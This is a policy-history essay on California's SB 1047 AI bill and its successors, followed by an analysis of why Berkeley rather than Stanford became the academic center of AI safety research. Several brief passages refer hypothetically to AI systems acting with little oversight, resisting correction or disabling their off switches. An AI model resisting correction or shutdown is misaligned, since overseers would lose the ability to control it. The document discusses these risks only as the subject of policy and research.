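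3. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them.

The bill's critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The part of the definition closest to loss of control covered harm on that scale caused by an AI system that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

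If a violation hurt people, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also sue for damages.

### The case for the bill

The political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill, which in California means it worked with Wiener to develop and promote it. On August 7, 2024, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that companies would not need a license or the government's permission to train or release a model, and would not automatically be liable if a catastrophe occurred.

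They also argued that voluntary promises were not enough, because companies have strong incentives to break them. This is a good argument for a law that makes companies do what they have already promised. Their argument that companies should not object to accountability if the risks were really science fiction is weaker, because a company could still spend a lot on audits and lawyers to guard against a danger that didn't exist.

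Bengio and colleagues responded to the charge that start-ups would leave the state by saying that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. The founder of the start-up Nous Research, who opposed the bill, said his company had begun moving its offices out of the state because of it. If the professors were right, moving would not have exempted the company. It would have had no duties as a developer anyway unless it trained a model above the bill's limits.

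A larger group of academics, led by Russell and the Berkeley statistician Bin Yu, published a second letter, *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024), in early September. They said they disagreed about the risks but all wanted Newsom to sign the bill. They noted that no existing model had used 10^26 operations, so the bill was about future models.

More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed their own letter supporting SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) names Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year, as a signatory.

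### The case against the bill

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford published the best-known attack on the bill on August 6. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), she made four main objections:

- Developers would be liable for other people's misuse of their models, although they can't predict every use.
- A compulsory "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models, because somebody might delete the programs they depended on.
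- Universities would lose access to the models they needed for research and teaching.
- The bill did nothing about existing harms such as bias and deepfakes.

Li said she was not against regulation and offered to help Wiener write a better bill. Bengio (2024) replied to her nine days later, calling the bill a "light touch and measured first step."

Andrew Ng thought lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models. He also worried that the word "reasonable" could let a prosecutor convince a jury, years later, that a developer's seemingly sensible precautions had not been good enough.

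Researchers at seven University of California campuses, including Berkeley, also signed a statement against the bill. CalChamber (2024), a business lobby that also opposed the bill, reports that the signers included professors, postdocs and graduate students from the University of California, but only postdocs and students from Stanford. CalChamber doesn't name the signers, so it is unclear how many were at Berkeley or whether any worked on AI safety. The signers said the bill would do broad damage "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits," and they considered tests of dangerous abilities unscientific.

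The complaint about testing was reasonable in 2024, when few good tests existed. It is weaker now, at least for cyberattacks, because researchers have since built tests such as Berkeley's CyberGym.

A third group signed *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (Stoica, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024). Its list of 228 signatures, which includes a few duplicates, begins with three Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. Most of the other signers are founders, engineers and investors.

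### Liability and the word "reasonable"

Li's claim about liability was too broad, at least for the final bill. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care only against critical harms, so a developer would not have been liable simply because someone misused its model. If a criminal had used a model to write scam emails, for example, the bill would have given the victim no claim against the developer. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who signed the academics' letter, told Li at the time that her account of liability did not match his understanding of the bill.

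Ng's objection is stronger. The bill listed four factors for courts to consider, including the quality of a company's safety protocol and how that protocol compared with those of similar developers. It called these factors "relevant but not conclusive," so a company that followed a good protocol could still lose in court.

Russell, Yu and colleagues answered that existing law already requires developers to take reasonable care. This is a good reply, since the uncertainty Ng described exists without the bill. But the bill would have let the attorney general act when a violation created imminent danger, even before anyone was hurt. That power was much of the bill's value to supporters, and it also gave companies a new reason to worry about what "reasonable" meant.

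### Open models and university research

The final bill required a developer to be able to stop training and shut down the copies of a model it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had explained in June, seven weeks before Li's article, that the shutdown requirement would not apply to downloaded open models, so Li's objection about a kill switch was mistaken when she made it.

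Companies that rent out computers would also have had to be able to shut down customers' work, but only for customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. The rule would not have affected a student who rented a few chips.

Universities were also far below the cost limits, as Li acknowledged. HAI, which she then co-directed, spent about an eighth of the $100 million limit on research in its 2025 financial year. Li feared that universities might cross the limits if public investment in academic AI grew enormously. But a university that trained a $100 million model could presumably afford to test it.

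The main danger to university research was indirect, because universities depend on companies such as Meta to release open models. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Wiener made several changes to meet this concern, including the $10 million limit and the restriction of some duties to models "controlled by the developer." But a developer's duty of care still included testing what might happen after other people modified its model, for example by removing its safeguards.

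If Meta had trained a successor to Llama 3.1 with 4 × 10^26 operations and found in tests that a modified version could give real help with a biological weapon, it would probably have had to keep the model closed. If Meta had then offered the model only through its own service, students could have asked it questions but not studied its internals.

Gonzalez wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models," including models that safety researchers need. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the August amendments but still expected the bill to push companies toward closed models. Russell, Yu and colleagues agreed that companies might think harder before releasing a model's weights and said this "would not be a bad thing." They argued that nobody can take an open model back and that companies should withhold those with unreasonable risks. The two sides largely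 agreed that the bill would discourage open releases, but disagreed about how much and about whether the dangerous models would be worth having.

The bill also used a form of the marginal-risk argument that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had made for open models. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but other covered models did not count as a source. A company could not excuse a dangerous release by showing that a rival's model was nearly as dangerous. Without this rule, a series of releases could each have escaped the law by adding only a little risk.

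The final text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It counts a fine-tuned copy of a model as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out the cheap modifications that most users make, which were the ones that worried open-source developers. A court might have corrected the mistake or found another way to hold the original developer responsible, but companies could not have known which.

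Gonzalez's prediction was much too strong for the models that existed in 2024. The largest Llama 3.1 model was below the limits, and much academic research uses far smaller models. The effect on larger models is harder to judge, because it depends on how dangerous they turned out to be and how cautious companies' lawyers were.

SB 1047 offered universities CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would be part of the University of California if possible. But the final version only set up a group to plan the cluster, and even that depended on the legislature later providing money. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) noted that CalCompute had shrunk to a feasibility study.

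### Supporters and opponents on each campus

The dispute can look like Russell's Berkeley against Li's Stanford, but both campuses were divided:

| | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Stuart Russell, Bin Yu, Hany Farid, AnnaLee Saxenian, Jessica Newman | Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez, Matei Zaharia |
| Stanford | Paul Edwards | Fei-Fei Li, Surya Ganguli, Andrew Ng (adjunct) |

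Of the 81 people listed on the academics' letter supporting the bill, 28 gave a Berkeley affiliation and five gave a Stanford one. Four people at Berkeley and two at Stanford signed the letter asking for a veto. The 28 Berkeley supporters were hardly representative of the university, since at least nine had posts or doctoral places at CHAI. Three Berkeley professors of electrical engineering and computer sciences signed each letter.

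The five Stanford supporters were Edwards and four doctoral students, none of them a professor of computer science. Stanford's prominent AI professors either opposed the bill or stayed off both lists. Berkeley itself is among the founding members and collaborators of the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI. The alliance opposed the bill in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, though that doesn't show that Berkeley's leaders agreed.

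Not everyone who worried about extinction publicly supported the bill. Dawn Song had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but signed neither the academics' letter nor the request for a veto.

### Financial interests on both sides

Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024). The biographical note beside her August article described her only as a computer scientist. The bill would have covered World Labs only if it spent more than $100 million training a single model, over two-fifths of what it had raised. But one of its investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the bill, and three people from the firm signed the letter asking for a veto.

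Stoica and Zaharia co-founded Databricks, which sells data and AI services and had released an open model, DBRX, earlier in 2024. The letter lists only their Berkeley affiliations. Ng runs a fund that starts and invests in AI companies, and had joined Amazon's board that spring. All three had promoted open software or free teaching for years, so their views may have shaped their business interests as much as the reverse.

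Hendrycks, who supported the bill, had helped found Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for safety. A law that required yearly audits could have brought it customers. Hendrycks gave up his stake in July 2024 after critics pointed this out. Elon Musk also supported the bill, although it would probably have covered his company xAI. That makes his support harder to explain by self-interest, unless he expected the rules to slow his rivals more than xAI.

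Russell had no comparable company, although CHAI's largest funder also supported Hendrycks's center. Disclosing these ties would have helped readers of all these letters, but it would not have settled whether the bill required a kill switch, which anyone could check in the text.

### The veto and the governor's working group

Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that a small model could be dangerous and a large one might do only harmless work, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. Fortune reports that he wanted rules for AI in high-risk settings. His criticism is fair, since cost is only a rough guide to danger. But a size and cost limit also spares small companies and universities from rules written for the largest developers, as Li and others had asked.

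Newsom asked Li for advice, along with Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's college of computing, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had taught law at Stanford and now headed the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization. Supporters of SB 1047 had some reason to worry about the choice of Li, because she was running an AI company while advising the governor. The bill would have created a state board on frontier models whose members could have no financial interest in the companies it regulated. However, the advisory group could only make recommendations.

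The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was one of its lead writers, and the contributors included Song and Gonzalez from Berkeley. The group recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders be able to test models without fear of legal action. It did not recommend banning the release of models with unreasonable risks.

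The report was more supportive of SB 1047's aims than Li's article. It said that evidence of risks from weapons and from loss of control had grown since the March draft. It warned against relying on computing power alone to decide which companies to regulate, but accepted it as a useful first filter.

### What later laws kept

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute. After the working group published its report, he added requirements that companies publish their safety plans and report incidents. The timing is good evidence that the report influenced the law. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047.

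SB 53 makes large AI companies disclose their safety protocols and protects employees who raise concerns (Nolan, 2025). Companies and members of the public can report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and another state department must recommend updates to the law every year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Newman, the only person in the campus table known to have publicly backed both of Sen. Scott Wiener's bills, said in a statement from the senator's office that SB 53 would help reveal "signs of threats in a timely manner."

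SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the one based on training costs. Instead, its heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This protects universities even better and addresses part of the working group's objection to relying on computing power alone.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, both on outside assessment of AI. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent organizations can assess AI systems, and that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and honesty. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) described an early version of AB 1405 as setting minimum standards for audits under any state law. It is unclear whether either final law requires any company to hire an auditor.

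| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group's report | SB 53 | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Required | Recommended more disclosure | Required | Not their subject |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Recommended | Required, usually within 15 days | Not their subject |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Recommended | Yes | Unclear |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Recommended | Not required | Rules for assessors and auditors |
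| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not recommended | Not required | Not their subject |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Not recommended | No | None known |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | Not applicable | $1 million per violation | Unclear |

The later laws kept most of SB 1047's disclosure requirements and dropped the requirements that could have stopped a release. The penalties also differ greatly. A first serious violation of SB 1047 involving a model like Grok 3 could have brought a penalty of about $80 million.

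Narrower bills also won over some former opponents. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that an early, voluntary version of SB 813 had support from people who had fought SB 1047. Russell, Hinton, Bengio and Lessig also supported it, in a letter from Fathom, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill. But their signatures are weak evidence of support for the law Newsom signed, because the bill changed so much. By June 2026 it was about a state commission on AI safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026).

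### Where the two sides still disagree

In July 2025 *Science* published "Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy," which Bommasani wrote with colleagues at both universities and elsewhere, including Li and Percy Liang at Stanford and Chayes, Song and Stoica at Berkeley. Stoica had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 less than a year earlier.

The authors argued that AI policy should rest on evidence, and that governments should make companies produce more of it, for example by disclosing their safety practices and protecting outside researchers who test their models. They also warned against using gaps in the evidence as an excuse for doing nothing. Russell and his co-signers had made a similar point in 2024, when they rejected the view that science had to advance further before the state could require any tests.

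Russell did not co-write the *Science* paper, and his demand for proof of safety before release goes much further than disclosure. The paper mainly calls for learning more about the risks so that governments can respond to them. The difference matters most for dangers nobody has seen yet. Under SB 53, a company that publishes a safety plan, follows it and reports its incidents can still release a model that many experts consider too dangerous. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to block the release.

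## Why Berkeley rather than Stanford became the academic center

Berkeley has the stronger claim to be the academic center of AI safety, but Stanford equals or beats it on several counts:

| Measure | Berkeley | Stanford | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors at the main safety center | 10 at CHAI, some of them at other universities | 21 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety | Stanford |
| Graduate students on alignment or language models | CHAI's 13 to 20 doctoral students, though not all work on these subjects | 4 of the Stanford center's 39 | Berkeley |
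| Alumni in safety work | 9 to 11 of CHAI's 16 former doctoral students | A few prominent people, but no comparable list | Probably Berkeley |
| Safety organizations with strong campus ties | 4 | None, though MATS began there | Berkeley |
| Signatures on the academics' letter for SB 1047 | 28 | 5 | Berkeley |
| Courses for credit | 3 | 4 | Stanford |
| Student groups | BASIS, which started SPAR | SAIA, which supplied SPAR's name and materials | Even |
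| Yearly funding | About $2.4 million from CHAI's last large grant | $36.2 million at HAI | Stanford |

The faculty and funding figures overstate Stanford's role in AI safety. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's 21 professors include an infectious disease doctor and a psychiatrist, and HAI spends most of its money on subjects other than safety. But Stanford is strong in verifying neural networks and in measuring what AI companies disclose. Someone who mainly worries about faulty software in aircraft could reasonably consider Stanford the academic center.

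Berkeley leads Stanford in research on loss of control and in the number of people who left to work on that problem or to found organizations. Any explanation has to account for that narrower lead.

### What donors gave each campus

In 2015, the year before CHAI opened, Stanford researchers did better than Berkeley's in a grant competition run by the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes awards of about $7 million to 37 research teams, funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Nearly 300 teams had applied.

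Stuart Russell's award was $342,727 (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*). Percy Liang of Stanford got $255,160 (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*), and Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford student, got $88,050 for a summer program on rationality. The two Stanford awards total $343,210, which is $483 more than Russell's.

At least three others at Stanford won awards that year: the economist Michael Webb and the computer scientists Alex Aiken and Stefano Ermon. At Berkeley, Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student, won one to study systems that do what a human operator would have done in their place. Stanford had at least five winners to Berkeley's two.

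Open Philanthropy's own grants for work on AI risk strongly favored Berkeley:

| Year | Berkeley | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5.56 million (CHAI) | None known |
| 2017 | $1.45 million (Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan) | $1.36 million (Liang) |
| 2018 | $1.15 million (Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar) | None known |
| 2019 | $1.31 million (Steinhardt and CHAI) | None known |
| 2020 | None known | $6,500 (Dorsa Sadigh's seminar) |
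| 2021 | $11.96 million (CHAI) | $1.50 million (Liang) |
| 2025 | $3.36 million (Steinhardt and Dragan) | $0.74 million (Christopher Potts) |
| Other years or date unclear | $1.66 million | $1.38 million |
| **Total** | **$26.4 million** | **$5.0 million** |

The totals may miss a few grants. They leave out SERI, which also studies other catastrophes, and money Open Philanthropy sent to Berkeley groups through BERI. Liang's second grant probably dates from November 2021, because Longterm Wiki mentions support from that month when describing a later grant for an engineer to work on his HELM tests.

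Berkeley got more than five times as much funding as Stanford, but two-thirds of Berkeley's funding went to CHAI. Excluding CHAI, Berkeley got $8.7 million and Stanford got $5.0 million.

The two universities are even closer in the number of professors who received this money. Open Philanthropy named at least seven at Berkeley as leaders of the work it funded: Russell, Levine, Dragan, Abbeel, Steinhardt, Dawn Song and the security researcher David Wagner. It named six at Stanford: Liang, Sadigh, Potts, Clark Barrett, Dan Boneh and Tatsunori Hashimoto. So Stanford had professors who were willing to take safety money, but it lacked a large center devoted to the subject.

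### Whether the money followed the people

Russell's interest in AI safety clearly preceded the funding. In a public lecture in Cambridge, England, which Krakovna (2015) announced more than a year before the CHAI grant, he argued that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required." The Future of Life Institute also thanked him, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark for their work on a research priorities document. Dewey later handled several of Open Philanthropy's grants for work on the two campuses, so the funder employed someone who already knew Russell's ideas well.

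Open Philanthropy sought out researchers to fund at Stanford. In March 2017 it gave Liang $25,000 to spend time helping it decide whether to fund him, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*. A larger grant a few months later supported Liang and three graduate students for four years. Open Philanthropy wanted that grant to train younger researchers, produce technical progress and help establish the field. It had nearly the same aims for its 2017 grant to Levine and Dragan at Berkeley, who each planned to spend about a fifth of their time on the project.

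Even so, Liang had already been involved in safety research. He had won the 2015 award, and his student Steinhardt had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. One of Open Philanthropy's main reasons for giving Boneh's group $100,000 was its high opinion of his doctoral student Florian Tramèr, who already worked on the security of machine learning. Donors mostly chose people who were already doing suitable work and paid for them to do more of it.

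The money may have mattered more for students. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $153,820 for alignment research by Barrett and Scott Viteri. Viteri is now one of only two students on the Stanford center's list whose topic is alignment. The new grants at Berkeley paid for many more students, including some who might otherwise have had to write a thesis on something else.

### Russell's early commitment and the CHAI grant

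Safety research at Berkeley started before the big grants and depended heavily on Russell, which suggests he was the main reason for the university's lead. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the work on assistance games, had begun his doctorate in 2013. Russell later advised or co-advised more than half of the doctoral students on CHAI's list.

Stanford had nobody in Russell's position. Liang was an assistant professor still building his reputation when he won his 2015 award, while Russell held a named chair and had written the standard AI textbook. An assistant professor who devotes himself to an unfashionable subject risks not getting tenure. Russell already had tenure, and his reputation could lend the subject credibility.

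However, much of Berkeley's safety research doesn't depend on Russell. His influence accounts for the start of CHAI much better than it accounts for CyberGym or *Jailbroken*. Song came to the field from computer security, and Steinhardt brought his own ideas from Stanford.

The 2016 grant also fits the timing, since Stanford was ahead in the 2015 awards and Berkeley overtook it the next year. Open Philanthropy expected a center to help researchers learn about the subject. A center can hold workshops, take interns and hire staff, which is difficult for a professor whose grant covers three students.

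The grant's effect is hard to separate from Russell's, because Open Philanthropy chose Berkeley largely for him and he wouldn't have announced the center without the money. CHAI's other campuses offer a rough test. Four of its eight founding professors were at Cornell and Michigan, and none was at Stanford. Neither Cornell nor Michigan became known as a center of AI safety, so a link to a well-funded center was apparently not enough without its director and most of its students on campus.

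Liang received about $3.1 million of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, or 62% of Stanford's total, so Open Philanthropy relied on him at Stanford almost as heavily as it relied on CHAI at Berkeley. In 2021 he started CRFM, a center that studies foundation models in general. With $17.7 million, he might have built something closer to CHAI. But his interests were broader than Russell's, and companies at the time wanted to know what these models could do, so he might have chosen CRFM anyway.

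### Steinhardt's move and the question of hiring

Hiring safety researchers is one sign that a department welcomes their work, and Berkeley's best example is Steinhardt, who became a professor there after finishing a Stanford doctorate under Liang. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records $1,111,000 over three years for his students' work on robustness, learning people's values and combining conflicting preferences.

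Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* lists another grant of $2,587,634 in May 2025. The two grants total about $3.7 million, more than Liang received.

If Steinhardt had become a professor at Stanford and won the same grants there, Stanford would have had $8.7 million and Berkeley $5.0 million, excluding CHAI, almost exactly the reverse of the actual totals. Stanford would probably also have had his doctoral students and a closer tie to Transluce. His hiring therefore explains most of Berkeley's funding lead outside CHAI.

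It is unclear why Steinhardt chose Berkeley or whether Stanford made him an offer. CHAI and the nearby institutes would have given him more colleagues in safety, but professors also choose jobs based on teaching duties, salary and their partners' careers. One hire is poor evidence of a department's culture, because the hiring committee may have hired him just for his work on machine learning.

People also moved in the other direction. Liang earned his doctorate at Berkeley, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Percy Liang*, and so did Sadigh, who joined Stanford's faculty after working on safe robots. Russell and Abbeel, like Steinhardt, have Stanford doctorates. With this much exchange, the two departments probably judge researchers by similar standards. Their hiring records give little support to the view that Berkeley was open to safety research and Stanford was closed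 to it.

### The institutes in the city of Berkeley

"Berkeley" often refers to the city, where several independent institutes worked on AI risk before CHAI existed. At least three of them received awards from the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute won an award for research on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality was to receive $111,757 to teach reasoning skills to AI researchers.

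The third was AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports an award of $49,310, which, with a smaller grant from Oxford, was enough to pay one part-time researcher for about a year. AI Impacts worked in the same city as the university, but the university doesn't deserve credit for the project's later surveys of machine learning researchers.

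Much of the later work also happened in Berkeley but outside the university. ARC, METR, FAR.AI and MATS have offices in the city, but the university doesn't employ their staff. Owain Evans, who was at Oxford when he won awards in 2015 and 2018, now leads a research group in Berkeley but is not a professor at the university.

The best evidence that the institutes attracted others is MATS, which started under Stanford's name with a Stanford sponsor but moved to Berkeley. If the universities had been the main attraction, it would have had good reason to stay at Stanford. It moved to where it could find mentors, most of whom didn't need a university post to teach.

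Open Philanthropy gave BERI about $3.7 million for the four cohorts that carried SERI's name, nearly three-quarters as much as it gave Stanford itself in AI risk grants.

The institutes also helped the campus. CHAI's students had critics nearby, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, and could take local jobs after their doctorates. BERI, which also worked for CHAI, received $59,400 to support Dragan's laboratory, according to Open Philanthropy.

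But a university doesn't need to be in Berkeley to get this kind of help. BERI picks groups from applicants, as Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program* describes, and many of those groups are at other universities. Stanford is only about an hour's drive away. The institutes probably made Berkeley more attractive to people who already cared about AI risk, but they could not award doctorates or offer the standing of a senior professor. They therefore explain why so many organizations are in the city much better than why the university has CHAI.

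### Stanford's companies and HAI

Corporate influence doesn't seem to explain why Berkeley rather than Stanford became the academic center. Stanford is closer to the large technology companies, and some of HAI's corporate donors might prefer research on business uses and present harms. But Berkeley's AI researchers weren't noticeably more independent, as BAIR's ties to Amazon and Google show.

Stanford HAI's idea of harm is a better explanation, at least for the years since 2019. Its *2018 Seed Grant Recipients* lists projects on how AI affects doctors' decisions, seasonal infection risk from a parasitic disease, and communication between people and robots. These are useful subjects, but a student who wanted to study loss of control over AI would have found little support in such a program.

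HAI has also tended to treat safety as reliability. Its *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* describes the Reluplex proofs about aircraft collision avoidance and a method by Liang and Pang Wei Koh for explaining why a neural network makes a particular prediction. The method estimates how the prediction would change if a given example were removed from the training data, which can help engineers find bad data. Neither project addresses whether a capable system would resist correction.

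However, Stanford's researchers had this outlook before HAI existed. In 2015 Aiken proposed software with a formal proof that its calculations follow the laws of probability. Ermon wanted reasoning methods with guaranteed accuracy, so that an engineer could rule out completely unexpected behavior in a self-driving car. Liang's project was about detecting failures and making learning systems more robust, while Russell's was about machines that learn what people want.

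HAI probably prolonged this difference but can't have caused it, because the difference was already visible in 2015. HAI gave Stanford's professors a large source of money for other subjects, and a student at Stanford was more likely to hear about bias or lost jobs than about machines that disable their off switches. Ermon was an exception. His $100,000 award from the Future of Life Institute in 2018 was for research on aligning AI with human values and on multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, which is very close to CHAI's subject. Stanford had people who could do this work but no center that brought them together.

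### Chance and accumulation

Perhaps Berkeley got an early lead by luck, and later researchers went where others already were. In a simple model of this process, each new researcher joins a campus with probability equal to its current share of researchers. If each campus starts with one researcher, every final split is equally likely, so one campus ends up with more than three-quarters of the researchers about half the time, even though neither is better. If Berkeley starts with three and Stanford with one, Berkeley ends up with the majority about seven times in eight.

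Luck played some part. Russell joined Berkeley's faculty in 1986, straight from his Stanford doctorate, when nobody was choosing a university for its work on AI safety. If he had stayed at Stanford, Open Philanthropy would probably have funded the center there.

Growth then led to more growth, as in the model above, but more in the city than on campus. CHAI can't take many more students to meet demand, because each one needs an advisor and years of funding. A nonprofit with donors can hire quickly and rent a bigger office. MATS had trained 446 fellows by 2026, while CHAI's public record lists 16 former doctoral students.

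The founders' own accounts don't show which cause mattered most. Russell said he needed a grant because his existing funds were committed, and MATS wanted to introduce its participants to researchers in Berkeley, but neither was comparing the two universities. The most plausible account is that Russell made Berkeley the obvious place for a center and Open Philanthropy's grant made the center large. Nearby institutes then gave the center's graduates a reason to stay and other people a reason to come. Departmental culture and company money seem to have mattered much less.

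### Is the balance shifting?

Berkeley has still received more than four times as much money as Stanford in known grants since 2025. Besides the money for Steinhardt's computing, Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records $775,000 for Dragan's lab in February 2025. The only Stanford grant known to be from that year is $743,500 for Potts's research on what happens inside AI models, described in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research*.

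Neither of the 2025 grants to Berkeley went to CHAI, though, and CHAI's five-year renewal ended in January 2026. Steinhardt's lab may be taking over some of CHAI's role. Its computing grant also covers other Berkeley researchers, so students in several groups could benefit. Dragan is on leave at Google DeepMind, and CHAI seems to have fewer new students than it used to. Berkeley's position will increasingly depend on professors other than Russell.

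Stanford is paying more attention to language models. Hashimoto received an undated grant of $880,000 for a large experiment on how well AI agents come up with ideas for machine learning research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*. The experiment is relevant to loss of control because AI systems that can do machine learning research might speed up their own development. Kiana Jafari, the executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, works on the governance of AI agents. But most of the center's students still work on other subjects, so it would need several years of new students to catch up with Berkeley.

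San Francisco may be a stronger rival to Berkeley than Stanford is. CAIS, Transluce, and the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic are all there. Steinhardt kept his Berkeley professorship but put his new laboratory in San Francisco.

Other universities are also gaining Berkeley-trained researchers. Hadfield-Menell teaches at MIT and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton. Tom Griffiths, one of CHAI's founding professors, has also moved to Princeton. Students no longer have to come to California to write a doctorate on alignment, though those who want to meet people from a dozen safety organizations in a week probably still should.
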